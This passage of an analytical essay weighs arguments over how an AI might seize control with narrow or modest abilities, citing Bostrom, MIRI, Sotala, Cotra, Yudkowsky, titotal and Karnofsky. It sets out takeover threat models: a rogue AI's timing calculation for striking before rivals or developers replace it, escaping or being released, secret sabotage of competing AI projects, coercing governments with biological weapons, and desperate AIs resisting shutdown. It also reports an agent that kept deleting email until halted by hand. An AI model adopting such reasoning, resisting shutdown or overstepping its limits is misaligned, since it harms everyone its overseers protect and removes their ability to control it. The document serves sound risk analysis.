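Davis also thought that Bostrom treated great intelligence as close to omnipotence, able to outwit eight billion people working together. He gave little weight to speed, arguing that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can if you wait ten times as long.

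In February 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis's versions of these claims are all stronger than Bostrom's own. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans. The argument also does not need intelligence to be a single quantity. MIRI leaves open whether an AI that rapidly improves its programming ability would also improve at the other skills that matter, or whether those skills would lag far behind.

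On speed, MIRI answers that a fast AI is dangerous precisely because it saves time. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a human scientist could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The figure of a million is based on a comparison of computer hardware with neurons, and concerns what is physically possible rather than what anyone has built.

Davis is right that waiting makes up for slowness when there's no deadline, but a struggle for control has many deadlines. Even then, fast thinking doesn't speed up everything else. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking, and humans would find it easier to monitor the AI's progress.

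The elephant comparison is weaker than it looks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* points out that some minds could relate to us as elephants do to mice, and others as humans do to mice. One harmless example doesn't show which kind an AI would be. MIRI adds that the AI advantages Bostrom describes, such as much faster hardware, have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains.

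The human example is also open to dispute. Bostrom says that people became powerful because greater intelligence let them pass on culture more efficiently and so accumulate knowledge over generations. In another comment, a reading group participant asks why general intelligence should get the credit, when the decisive change may have been in storing and communicating information. If so, an AI's ability to share what it learns among its copies might matter more than how clever each copy is.

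Davis's objection is strongest against the idea that an AI vastly better than humans at everything must have some attack that works. Such an AI might be better in ways that don't help, or extra intelligence might achieve little on the problems that remain. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that intelligence has such limits in some domains, including predicting the behaviour of the human brain, which would limit how well an AI could manipulate people. The objection is weaker against an AI with a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because he defines superpowers by success at particular tasks. An AI that can reliably break into the computer systems its opponents depend on has power over them, whatever its overall intelligence.

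## Can one strong advantage and adequate skill elsewhere be enough?

In 2016, Sotala gave an example of how one strong advantage and adequate skill elsewhere could be enough to take control. An AI becomes better at biological attack than humans are at biological defence, but has only moderate skill in logistics and production. It devastates human society with plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build up its own infrastructure and occupy the facilities people have abandoned.

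This AI never goes through an intelligence explosion. People who argue about takeoff often ask how far intelligence can rise above the human level, and how soon a self-improving AI would hit diminishing returns. Sotala thinks neither question may matter if a fairly small lead in one field is enough to take control. Ordinary economic growth has often given one attacker a temporary advantage over others without producing a sudden leap in intelligence.

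Sotala's 2018 chapter on crucial capabilities concentrates on three that can do major damage: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. Sotala also drops the assumption that an AI has to escape, which would require it to be good at breaking out. He explains that its makers might release it for profit, for terrorist or ethical reasons, because they trust it, or because they are close to death and have little to lose. An AI that officially only advises a company could also end up running it, if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

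### What sets the required levels

How good an AI must be at biological or computer attacks depends on the defences it faces and on whether attack is easier than defence in that field. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks attackers usually benefit from new technology first because bureaucracy, law and ethics don't slow them down. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attempt. Where attack is much easier than defence, even a small lead may be enough.

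That asymmetry describes a single attack better than a whole takeover. An AI that prepares in secret has to avoid detection at every stage, because defenders need to notice it only once. Schneier also observes that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system.

Sotala suggests that an AI might do better than human attackers have, partly because some attacks would be less dangerous to it. Countries generally avoid using engineered pandemics partly because the disease could easily spread back to them, but an AI has no body to infect. It might therefore use a weapon that humans could also build but wouldn't dare to use. The risk of harming itself can also deter an AI. It needs electricity in a way that humans don't, so an attack that brings down the power grid might hurt it more than its opponents. The more selectively an AI can target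 its opponents' resources, the less it risks by attacking.

Besides an offensive skill, the AI would need at least enough ability to rebuild and to keep electricity and industry running afterwards. If it destroyed civilization while it still depended on power stations run by people, it would soon shut down too.

The methods an AI can use also depend on its goals. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi might accept the destruction of civilization if that removed a threat, while one that values the people now alive needs gentler methods. Caring about human happiness in general doesn't protect people in the same way, because an AI with that goal might kill everyone and later recreate large numbers of people in simulations.

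Sotala doesn't work out how the choice of weapon changes the other skills an AI needs, but the differences are large:

| Main advantage | What a successful attack leaves | What the AI must then do at least adequately |
|---|---|---|
| Biological warfare | Machines and buildings, with far fewer people to run them | Run power, industry and repairs with little human labour |
| Cyberwarfare | People and most equipment | Keep hijacked systems working while their owners try to recover them |
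| Social manipulation | Almost everything, including a working economy | Plan well and keep its human supporters loyal |

The most destructive of the three requires the most production. A persuasive AI could leave production to people, but it would have to keep persuading them. Which skills every plan needs at an adequate level, and whether a great strength can make up for a weakness, are separate questions.

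### Why an AI might act before it could win

An AI needs only a major strategic advantage to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't have to rebuild anything afterwards, so it can do without most of the production capacity that taking control would require. This lower threshold matters more because, as Sotala argues, some hostile AIs would act before they were strong enough to take control.

Suppose two AIs could each take over if they prepared long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. So each does best to act when its overall chance of success is highest, and that chance might still be slim.

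A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let p(t) be an AI's chance of winning if it acts at time t, and let rivals strike first at an average rate of r per year. The chance that no rival has moved by time t is e^(−rt), so the AI's overall chance is

P(t) = p(t) · e^(−rt)

Suppose p rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years. With no rivals, the AI should wait the full ten years. If rivals strike on average once every two years (r = 0.5), it should act after two years, when an attempt has only a 20% chance of winning. Its overall chance, counting the risk that a rival strikes first, is about 7%. Waiting ten years would reduce that to less than 1%.

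The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the AI gets nothing if a rival moves first. But r could also be the rate at which developers discover hostile AIs or replace them with newer models. An AI with no AI rivals could then have the same reason to hurry.

An AI that expects humans to destroy it soon may also attack without knowing whether it could rebuild afterward, because doing nothing looks worse. Sotala suggests that an AI might also break away without seeking control, only to gain more autonomy and protect itself from stronger AIs.

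In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems that don't share human values. The systems try to break free despite poor odds, because they expect a more capable competitor to arrive. People eventually contain them, but only after catastrophic damage. Such a disaster could make a later takeover easier by weakening institutions and making it harder for countries to coordinate. So we may learn little from the first serious attack about how capable an AI must be to win.

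### How moderate is "moderate"?

Sotala's plague scenario requires more than "moderate" skill in logistics and production, because the drone factories need electricity, parts and raw materials, and the suppliers of all three have just lost most of their workers.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. At first, the AIs would have to keep power plants and data centres working. Later they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and construct new buildings and power sources. Cotra thinks this takes "a very broad array of very extreme capabilities", which current systems clearly lack.

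Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, provides a useful scale for judging how well machines can run a whole sector of the economy:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce anything at all in that sector without humans, however slowly.
- Parity comes when removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the humans.
- Supremacy comes when removing the humans would speed it up.

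Cotra says that removing all the humans from any major sector would always have stopped its output entirely. By this measure, even the least demanding level of production skill would be unprecedented. She expects AIs to reach supremacy in AI research first, and then adequacy in AI production, which covers everything from mines and power plants to chips.

If she is right about the order, an AI that could barely run its own industry would already be better than humans at AI research and probably very quick to learn other skills. So a plan that kills everyone would not become possible much earlier than Sotala's model seems to suggest. The AI could still be weak at some things, but it would hardly be the "dumb" AI that Sotala worried about.

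How soon AIs could become self-sufficient is very uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee doubts this mainly because robots lack the dexterity of human hands and are much less durable than human bodies. To sustain themselves, robots have to repair or replace one another at least as fast as they break. A robot that lasts a week has to restore at least one other robot that week on top of its other work, while one that lasts five years has five years to do it. Lee also points out that many skills aren't in any textbook. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

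Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on that unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could learn by trial and error. Vadim Kosoy made a similar point in a comment on Sotala's post. As industry becomes more automated, it will be easier for AIs to survive without people, and they will have more systems to attack. An AI could then take over production capacity that ordinary businesses had already built.

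But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly hold robust control while people still did key physical jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligences could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Lee agrees that an AI could in principle run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

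The answer depends heavily on how many people an AI would need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of workers. She worries most about the point when thousands or hundreds would be enough, because an AI might then get by with a small group it had coerced or recruited. Lee doubts that the number could fall that far without fully capable robots, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. If he's right, an AI would need the cooperation of a large part of the economy, and moderate skill at logistics would have to include governing millions of people who might strike or rebel.

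### Would a small lead last?

In Sotala's model, an AI's lead only has to be large enough to overcome the defences that exist at the time. People start to respond once the AI attacks, so it also has to finish before they catch up. A brief lead may let it cause terrible damage without securing lasting control.

One of Sotala's own examples shows how quickly surprise can wear off. He cites the September 11 hijackings as an attack that nobody had used before. Little more than an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, passengers on a fourth plane, who had heard about the earlier crashes by phone, fought back and prevented the hijackers from reaching their target. The passengers had learned what kind of attack they were facing, but they hadn't become more skilled than the hijackers.

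Defenders can also use AI. Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this objection in *My response to AI 2027* to a scenario in which nearly everyone dies after AIs become superhuman. He notes that even in the scenario's pessimistic version, people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He finds it inconsistent to give a hostile AI extraordinary technology while defenders keep roughly what they have today. If both sides get such technology, a biological attack is much less certain to succeed.

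A participant in the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replied that AIs would develop the new defences. In the AI 2027 scenario, all the best AIs are allied, so they could refuse to develop a technology that threatened their plan, or make a poor version of it. Buterin's view would require many independent AIs, but even hundreds of companies might train similar systems on similar data.

A small lead is much more likely to last if the attacker's allies also design the defences. If some of the most capable systems work honestly for humans, an AI with one narrow advantage has to win before those systems can respond. This is less of a problem for an AI that leads in every field, because it could switch to another kind of attack when the first stopped working.

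Narrow advantages also give defenders something specific to work on. In comments on Sotala's summary of the chapter, one reader realised that reducing civilization's general weaknesses, for example through work on biological risks, could also reduce the danger from AI. Another asked whether some safeguards might stop a "dumb" AI even if they would fail against a superintelligence. Sotala thought they probably existed but found it hard to say what they would be.

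### From damage to control

In the 2016 example, the plague removes much of the opposition but doesn't give the AI control of anything. The AI still has to take over what remains before the survivors organise. If it fails, it has used a major strategic advantage to cause a catastrophe, but the world may still end up under human control.

The crucial capabilities in the 2018 chapter raise the same problem, since Sotala chose them largely for the damage they can do. Two of his four example scenarios rely on them. In one, the desperate AIs do enormous harm but lose. In the other, an AI gains a decisive advantage, but as Google's strategic adviser. The company follows its advice, grows too powerful for society to stop, and uses AI-written code that secretly sabotages competing AI projects. Google already has the money, staff and data centres, so the AI never has to build an economy from ruins.

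AIs could also use threats to turn destructive power into control. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman, a researcher, describes AIs that threaten mutually assured destruction with biological weapons and offer technology and other advantages to countries that cooperate. This could work without killing most of the people whose labour the AIs need.

An AI that threatens governments with a weapon has to reveal itself and convince them that it can use the weapon and will spare them if they obey. If it depends on human-run power stations, their operators can threaten it in return. It also needs enough political skill to keep its opponents from uniting. A weapon could still be the decisive advantage, but the AI would need much more than moderate skill at logistics to turn it into lasting control.

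### If people respond badly

All these difficulties depend on people defending themselves reasonably well. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) thinks that most takeover stories assume too much by pitting a sufficiently intelligent AI against a reasonably competent civilization. He wants more attention paid to what a moderately intelligent AI could do to a civilization that handles new technological threats badly.

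The AIs in his scenario are slightly better than humans in the relevant fields and can do original scientific work, but they can't rapidly improve themselves. They work slowly with human sympathisers on a biological weapon, partly in public. A competent civilization would catch them, but here the people who object have no power, and those with power are busy, unconvinced or involved themselves. In other cases, a government orders a company to drop its safety measures, or a company skips an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%. An AI might not need to manipulate anyone, since some people would help for excitement or profit.

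Kendiukhov lists real mistakes as evidence. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a model's reward, which trained it to produce text as sexually explicit as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages. Her attempts to stop it failed until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand.

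These incidents make it plausible that an AI could get access or freedom without much skill. They are weaker evidence about what would happen next. The mistakes were embarrassing but did fairly little damage, and people noticed them and could recover. An attack that killed thousands would probably get a more serious response, even from the same institutions.

Kendiukhov allows that a full takeover may require significantly superhuman ability, and says the AIs he describes lack the decisive advantage that most takeover scenarios assume. But modest abilities could be enough if the defenders were very incompetent. They would have to keep failing after the danger became obvious, which is a stronger assumption than their failing to prevent the first disaster.

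A commenter on Kendiukhov's post argued that the incompetence of AIs could also stop AI development before it produced one dangerous enough to kill everyone. AI research depends on many things working, including chip factories, laboratories and a usable internet. If mediocre AIs filled the internet with scams and insecure code, they might wreck the conditions for building better ones. Another commenter hoped that a near-miss that caused severe damage would make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov shares that hope and thinks most futures in which humanity survives include an event like this.

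He also overstates his case by claiming that extremely low-competence scenarios don't exist yet. In *Slopworld 2035*, AI that is dumber than humans disempowers and destroys humanity, helped by hype, overconfidence and greed. According to another commenter, Kokotajlo doesn't think the American government in *AI 2027* is competent either.

Even if smaller disasters came first, they would help only if people recognised them as warnings. That seems likely if AIs cause visible destruction, but less likely if they gain influence by giving profitable advice. A company whose AI adviser keeps making it richer may see no failure to learn from, even as the adviser becomes harder to overrule.

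## Can technology design be the one superhuman skill?

An AI that attacks with a disease or by hacking still has to hold what it wins, and it may have no army, no factories and few allies. Technology design might make up for all three. If an AI could design machines that build more of themselves from common materials, those machines could serve as its factories, workers and soldiers, and it would have much less need to win anyone over. This is why people who argue that one superhuman skill would be enough so often cite technology design, which Bostrom calls technology research and lists among the superpowers an AI might have.

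The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which means using tiny machines to build things molecule by molecule. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Living cells already contain molecular machines made of protein, so he thought people could begin by designing new proteins and use them to build tougher and more versatile machines. He later worked out designs for factories with belts, gears and arms on the scale of molecules. Such a factory could build another like it, so the number of factories could double repeatedly.

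### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2008) applied the idea to AI in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that a mind that thinks far faster than people would first want "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the world on a large scale without waiting for people to make and deliver things. Nanotechnology fits this need because very small machines work very fast, and atoms provide an endless supply of identical parts.

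In his example, the AI works out how proteins fold, designs some useful proteins, has commercial laboratories make them, and uses the resulting crude machines to build better machines. He imagined this might take about a week from when the AI could first solve the folding problem.

Yudkowsky didn't insist on this route. He listed a few ways to speed it up and admitted he didn't know which would work. He compared the AI to a hacker who combines several minor weaknesses to gain full control of a computer and tries another path when one is blocked.

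*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, describes a deadlier version in which the nanomachines build "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. The essay presents this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably think of something better.

In both versions, as in the one Bostrom borrowed, only the design work has to be superhuman. But that work requires physics, chemistry, biology, computing and a sense of what tends to go wrong in a laboratory. An AI far above humans at all of these would have broader abilities than the phrase "one superhuman skill" suggests.

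### From a design to control

A design alone gives an AI no power. To gain power from a new technology, the AI has to model the physics, choose a design, test it, have it built, mass-produce it and deploy it, all while staying undetected until nobody can stop the AI.

Superhuman design skill helps most at the beginning. It can replace a large staff of theorists but not computing power. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large molecules, so chemists rely on approximations, and a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. The AI therefore needs a lot of hardware, which it has to buy or steal if it doesn't already have access to it.

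The AI can also choose a design that makes the later steps easier. It might settle for a slightly worse machine that needs fewer tests, cheaper materials or less human help. In the earlier notation, a clever choice lowers m_i for the skills needed in those steps. How much easier the AI can make them depends on what physics allows as well as on how clever the AI is.

Testing is the most disputed step, because nobody knows how often a superhuman designer would be right the first time.

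Someone then has to make the first working copy. If suppliers already sell the parts, the AI needs only money, plausible emails and perhaps one helper. If the design needs equipment that doesn't exist yet, the AI has to run a construction project, and exceptional skill at chemistry won't prevent contractor delays.

Design skill can replace an industrial base only if the AI designs a machine that can copy itself. A much better missile would still need mines, factories and workers to produce it. But a gram of self-copying machines would become about a million tonnes after 40 doublings, which takes 40 days if they double daily and more than three years if they double monthly. These machines would be very hard to design, because they would have to find energy and raw materials outside the laboratory and keep working in wind, water and dirt.

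New weapons can replace soldiers during deployment, but the AI still has to decide when to use them and against whom. An AI trying to kill everyone in one surprise attack needs little political judgement, although RAND's team listed control of physical systems as only one of four requirements for extinction. An AI trying to rule has to predict which threats will make governments give in and which will make them fight, and no invention provides that knowledge.

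Design skill also does little to hide a hired technician or a failed test. It helps keep a project secret mainly by making it shorter. If investigators have a 5% chance of discovering the project each month, it has about a 99% chance of staying secret for a week, 54% for a year and 0.2% for ten years. An AI that openly invents things for its owners needs to hide only what it intends to do with the inventions.

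### How much can thinking replace experiments?

The computational physicist who writes as titotal looked for the science behind Yudkowsky's phrase in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky seems to have invented it, but diamondoid mechanosynthesis is a real field. Its researchers want to use tools to place atoms or small molecules exactly where they are needed, and to build structures from diamond-like materials stiff enough to work as machine parts.

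From the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to make this happen, hoping to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its theorists simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then release them. Release was difficult because the pair had lower energy if it stayed attached to the tool. In the simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

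Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. After ten months of work on diamond, it had a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether a pair of atoms had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and had more success, but it did not succeed in building anything atom by atom.

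For titotal, this is the kind of practical problem that theorists miss. All the calculations about the best tool were useless for building a nanofactory because nobody could see the surface properly. Better thinking might still have helped, since a designer who knew laboratories well might have begun with silicon. titotal suggests that if the theorists had also studied silicon, they might have produced something an experimenter could use.

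At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. How much could an AI shorten that? Suppose a programme would take people T₀ years, with a fraction f of the time spent on thinking and simulation and the rest on experiments. An AI does the thinking a times as fast. It gets through the experiments b times as fast, either by running them more quickly or by needing fewer of them. The programme then takes

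T = T₀ × (f/a + (1 − f)/b)

If T₀ is 60 years and half of it is thinking, infinitely fast thought still leaves 30 years of experiments. Finishing in three years then requires b to be about 10, and finishing in a week requires about 1,600. The even split is invented, but the formula shows why speed of thought alone does little to determine how long the work takes, and the disagreement is mostly about b.

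Protein folding is the best case for a large b. It was unsolved when Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, and many people doubted that a computer could solve it. AlphaFold can now predict most protein structures well enough to save much laboratory work. However, it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Where nobody has taken the necessary measurements and theory can't predict them, an AI has to take them itself, however clever it is.

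In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives an example of how hard it can be for people to find out what works. For decades, researchers built most neural networks with a component called a sigmoid before they discovered that a simpler one worked better. He fears that humans will have to make AI safe on the first critical try, with methods that are just as immature. An AI that secretly builds unfamiliar machines would face a similar problem. It would presumably need fewer failed attempts than people, but we can't work out how many fewer just from knowing that it is smarter.

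One commenter on titotal's post thought it had missed the main question of whether a million superintelligences could invent such machines within a few years. He expected them to have many brilliant ideas but run short of experimental data or computing power. His wild guess was a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would be made of diamondoid.

He suggested spreading the uncertainty over orders of magnitude of research effort. For example, the first tenfold increase over what humans have done might have a 5% chance of being enough, and the next a 5% chance if the first wasn't. With n tenfold increases, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. A thousand times as much research as humans have done would then give only a 14% chance, and reaching 50% would take 13 or 14 tenfold increases. He offered 5% only as an illustration. At 20% per step, a thousandfold increase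 would give 49%, so the result depends mostly on how optimistic the chosen percentage is.

titotal replied that the AIs would face a dilemma. If they relied on people in laboratories, the work would go at a human pace. If they wanted to replace those people, they would first have to build a specialised automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably years. The commenter thought the humans could simply serve as the AIs' hands, and that such a laboratory might take less than a year, given "an obedient human nation of servants".

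But an AI with a nation of servants already has most of what the invention was supposed to provide. As titotal points out, nanotechnology developed after a takeover can't explain how the takeover happened. The commenter himself thought the AIs would probably have a better way of taking over if the invention took ten years or more. More plausibly, a company that wants new products gives its AI a large laboratory. The AI could then run its experiments without ruling anyone, though employees might notice something wrong.

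### Is nanotechnology only an example?

A natural reply to titotal is that the argument never depended on diamond. One commenter proposed the term "super-powerful nanofactory-like thing" instead, which titotal preferred because it doesn't sound like an established scientific term. Another participant had started to say "covalently bonded" bacteria, since "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond this way. titotal thought this was worse because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the name doesn't distinguish the invention from existing life.

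The broader claim, that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, is much easier to defend. titotal is more than 95% confident in it, but gives the diamondoid version at most a 10% chance. Another commenter explained that stiffness would let diamondoid machines place every atom reliably. In softer machines, as in living cells, parts drift into place, steps sometimes fail, and many other mechanisms have to repair and recycle the results. Machines made without diamond are more feasible, but they may lack much of the superiority over ordinary biology that was supposed to make them decisive.

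Nanotechnology can also make the argument less convincing to people who know some physics. *For FAI*, a forum post about the use of nanotechnology as a standard example, complains that such claims sweep the physics under the rug and set off "every crackpot alarm". The field's record of predictions gives readers another reason for doubt. For example, titotal quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

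Still, Yudkowsky is right that ruling out one invention doesn't rule out all of them. If an AI had ten possible inventions, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 65%. But the chances probably aren't independent, because most new physical technologies need tests, equipment and production. If the AI can't get those things secretly or quickly, most of its ideas will fail for the same reason. In the worst case, ten ideas are hardly better than one. An AI with several different kinds of invention, including software that needs no factory, would have a much better chance than one with ten designs for a nanomachine.

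### Recent discoveries and work in the laboratory

Current AI systems are most successful at research where they can check their own ideas. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, and that it is slower and more expensive in the life sciences.

Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build anything. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in September 2026, introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify the proof, with a budget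 of $300 and 72 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Its results were very uneven, as it solved one problem in all six attempts, once for only $47, and failed every time on 63 others.

That changed within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the results, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including solutions from outside the test and any by people. Many of them came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test began.

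In their paper on the test, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) complain that companies announce their successes and not their failures, which gives "a numerator without a denominator". The figure of 17 out of 68 is therefore not a success rate. The test can also understate an AI's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean may be harder than finding it. When people formalised an earlier 18-page proof by an OpenAI model, it became 1.2 million lines of code.

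Even with those cautions, AI has now found mathematical ideas that specialists looked for and missed. That makes superhuman design more believable in fields where most of the work is thinking. It is poor evidence about designing new machines, because a machine that works in every simulation may still fail when it is built and tested, whereas a proof only has to be checked.

Biology is a harder test, and its most publicised result is disputed. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database, found more than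 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic said this would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for an unusual version of the enzyme.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery is essentially the same as his own unpublished finding. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Scripps News), he says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He suggests that information about it may have reached the model in training, or that the search may have involved much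 more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He finds the second explanation more plausible.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA sequences directly and recognising the odd repeats. This supports the Anthropic researchers' position by making it less likely that a person pointed out the pattern during the search. It doesn't establish what the model had learned beforehand, or how much the scientists' choice of enzyme and database narrowed the problem.

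Even if Claude found the pattern by itself, it discovered a natural system rather than designing one. Human scientists ran all the experiments, and nobody knows yet what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. The search is good evidence that AI can do weeks of expert reading in a day. That would help an AI with the first steps from designing a technology to gaining power, but the search shows very little about the later steps.

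The most direct evidence about those steps comes from a trial of AI as an adviser to beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks formed a series that simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best available AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received training only in safety and, before they were divided into groups, in how to use the models.

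Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The people with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, however. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate was also consistent with no benefit.

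The failures came partly from the novices' clumsiness and partly from errors in design, since the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands.

The trial gives reason to doubt that an AI could use any willing person to do its physical work. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that employs trained technicians, because they already have the practical knowledge the novices lacked. The models are also more than a year old, and there appears to be no comparable trial of 2026 models yet.

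## Could AI systems take control with no superhuman skill?

Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes in 2022 that AIs unable to invent a decisive weapon might still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He agrees that an AI with Bostrom's superpowers could do it, but he thinks the danger would remain even if no AI were ever much more capable than a person. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

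Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would want this. He asks readers to suppose that people keep building AIs that happen to coordinate against humanity, and then argues as follows:

1. A company trains an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the company can use its training hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies.
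3. The copies earn money to pay for more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Their population could grow into the billions.
4. They secure places where people can't shut them down, and build up enough strength there to overpower everyone else.

He compares the AIs to a fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are about as numerous as we are and are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He argues that since we would worry about these people, we should also worry about the AIs.

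The comparison leaves out the AIs' greatest weakness. Humans couldn't reach people on another planet, but the AIs would run on servers in buildings that humans own, guard and supply with electricity. So the argument depends heavily on the fourth step.

### Three hundred million workers

For the second step, Karnofsky uses figures based on Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

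10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

or roughly 300 million. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google and over 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves. It is also about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. The copies' share of the work could be larger, because a copy that never stops puts in about 4.2 times the hours of someone with a 40-hour week. In hours worked, 300 million copies would match about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

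The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If a copy needed ten times as much, the company could run only 30 million. According to the essay *Counting AGIs*, copies that need a lot of computing might leave the world almost unchanged at first, while copies that need little would transform it suddenly.

Good evidence suggests that running a copy of an AI takes far fewer chips than training it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. But a company may not have its training chips free to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that an AI company would use about 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments.

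This is a stronger objection to a sudden boom in AI research than to a takeover. The copies that serve customers still count toward the population, and in Karnofsky's story they could join the others. Only the 40% of hardware that goes to training and experiments reduces the number of copies, and a company with a human-level AI could probably raise the money to replace that hardware.

### How many could run now?

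Karnofsky's example is set around 2036, but companies' existing hardware already allows a rough comparison. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

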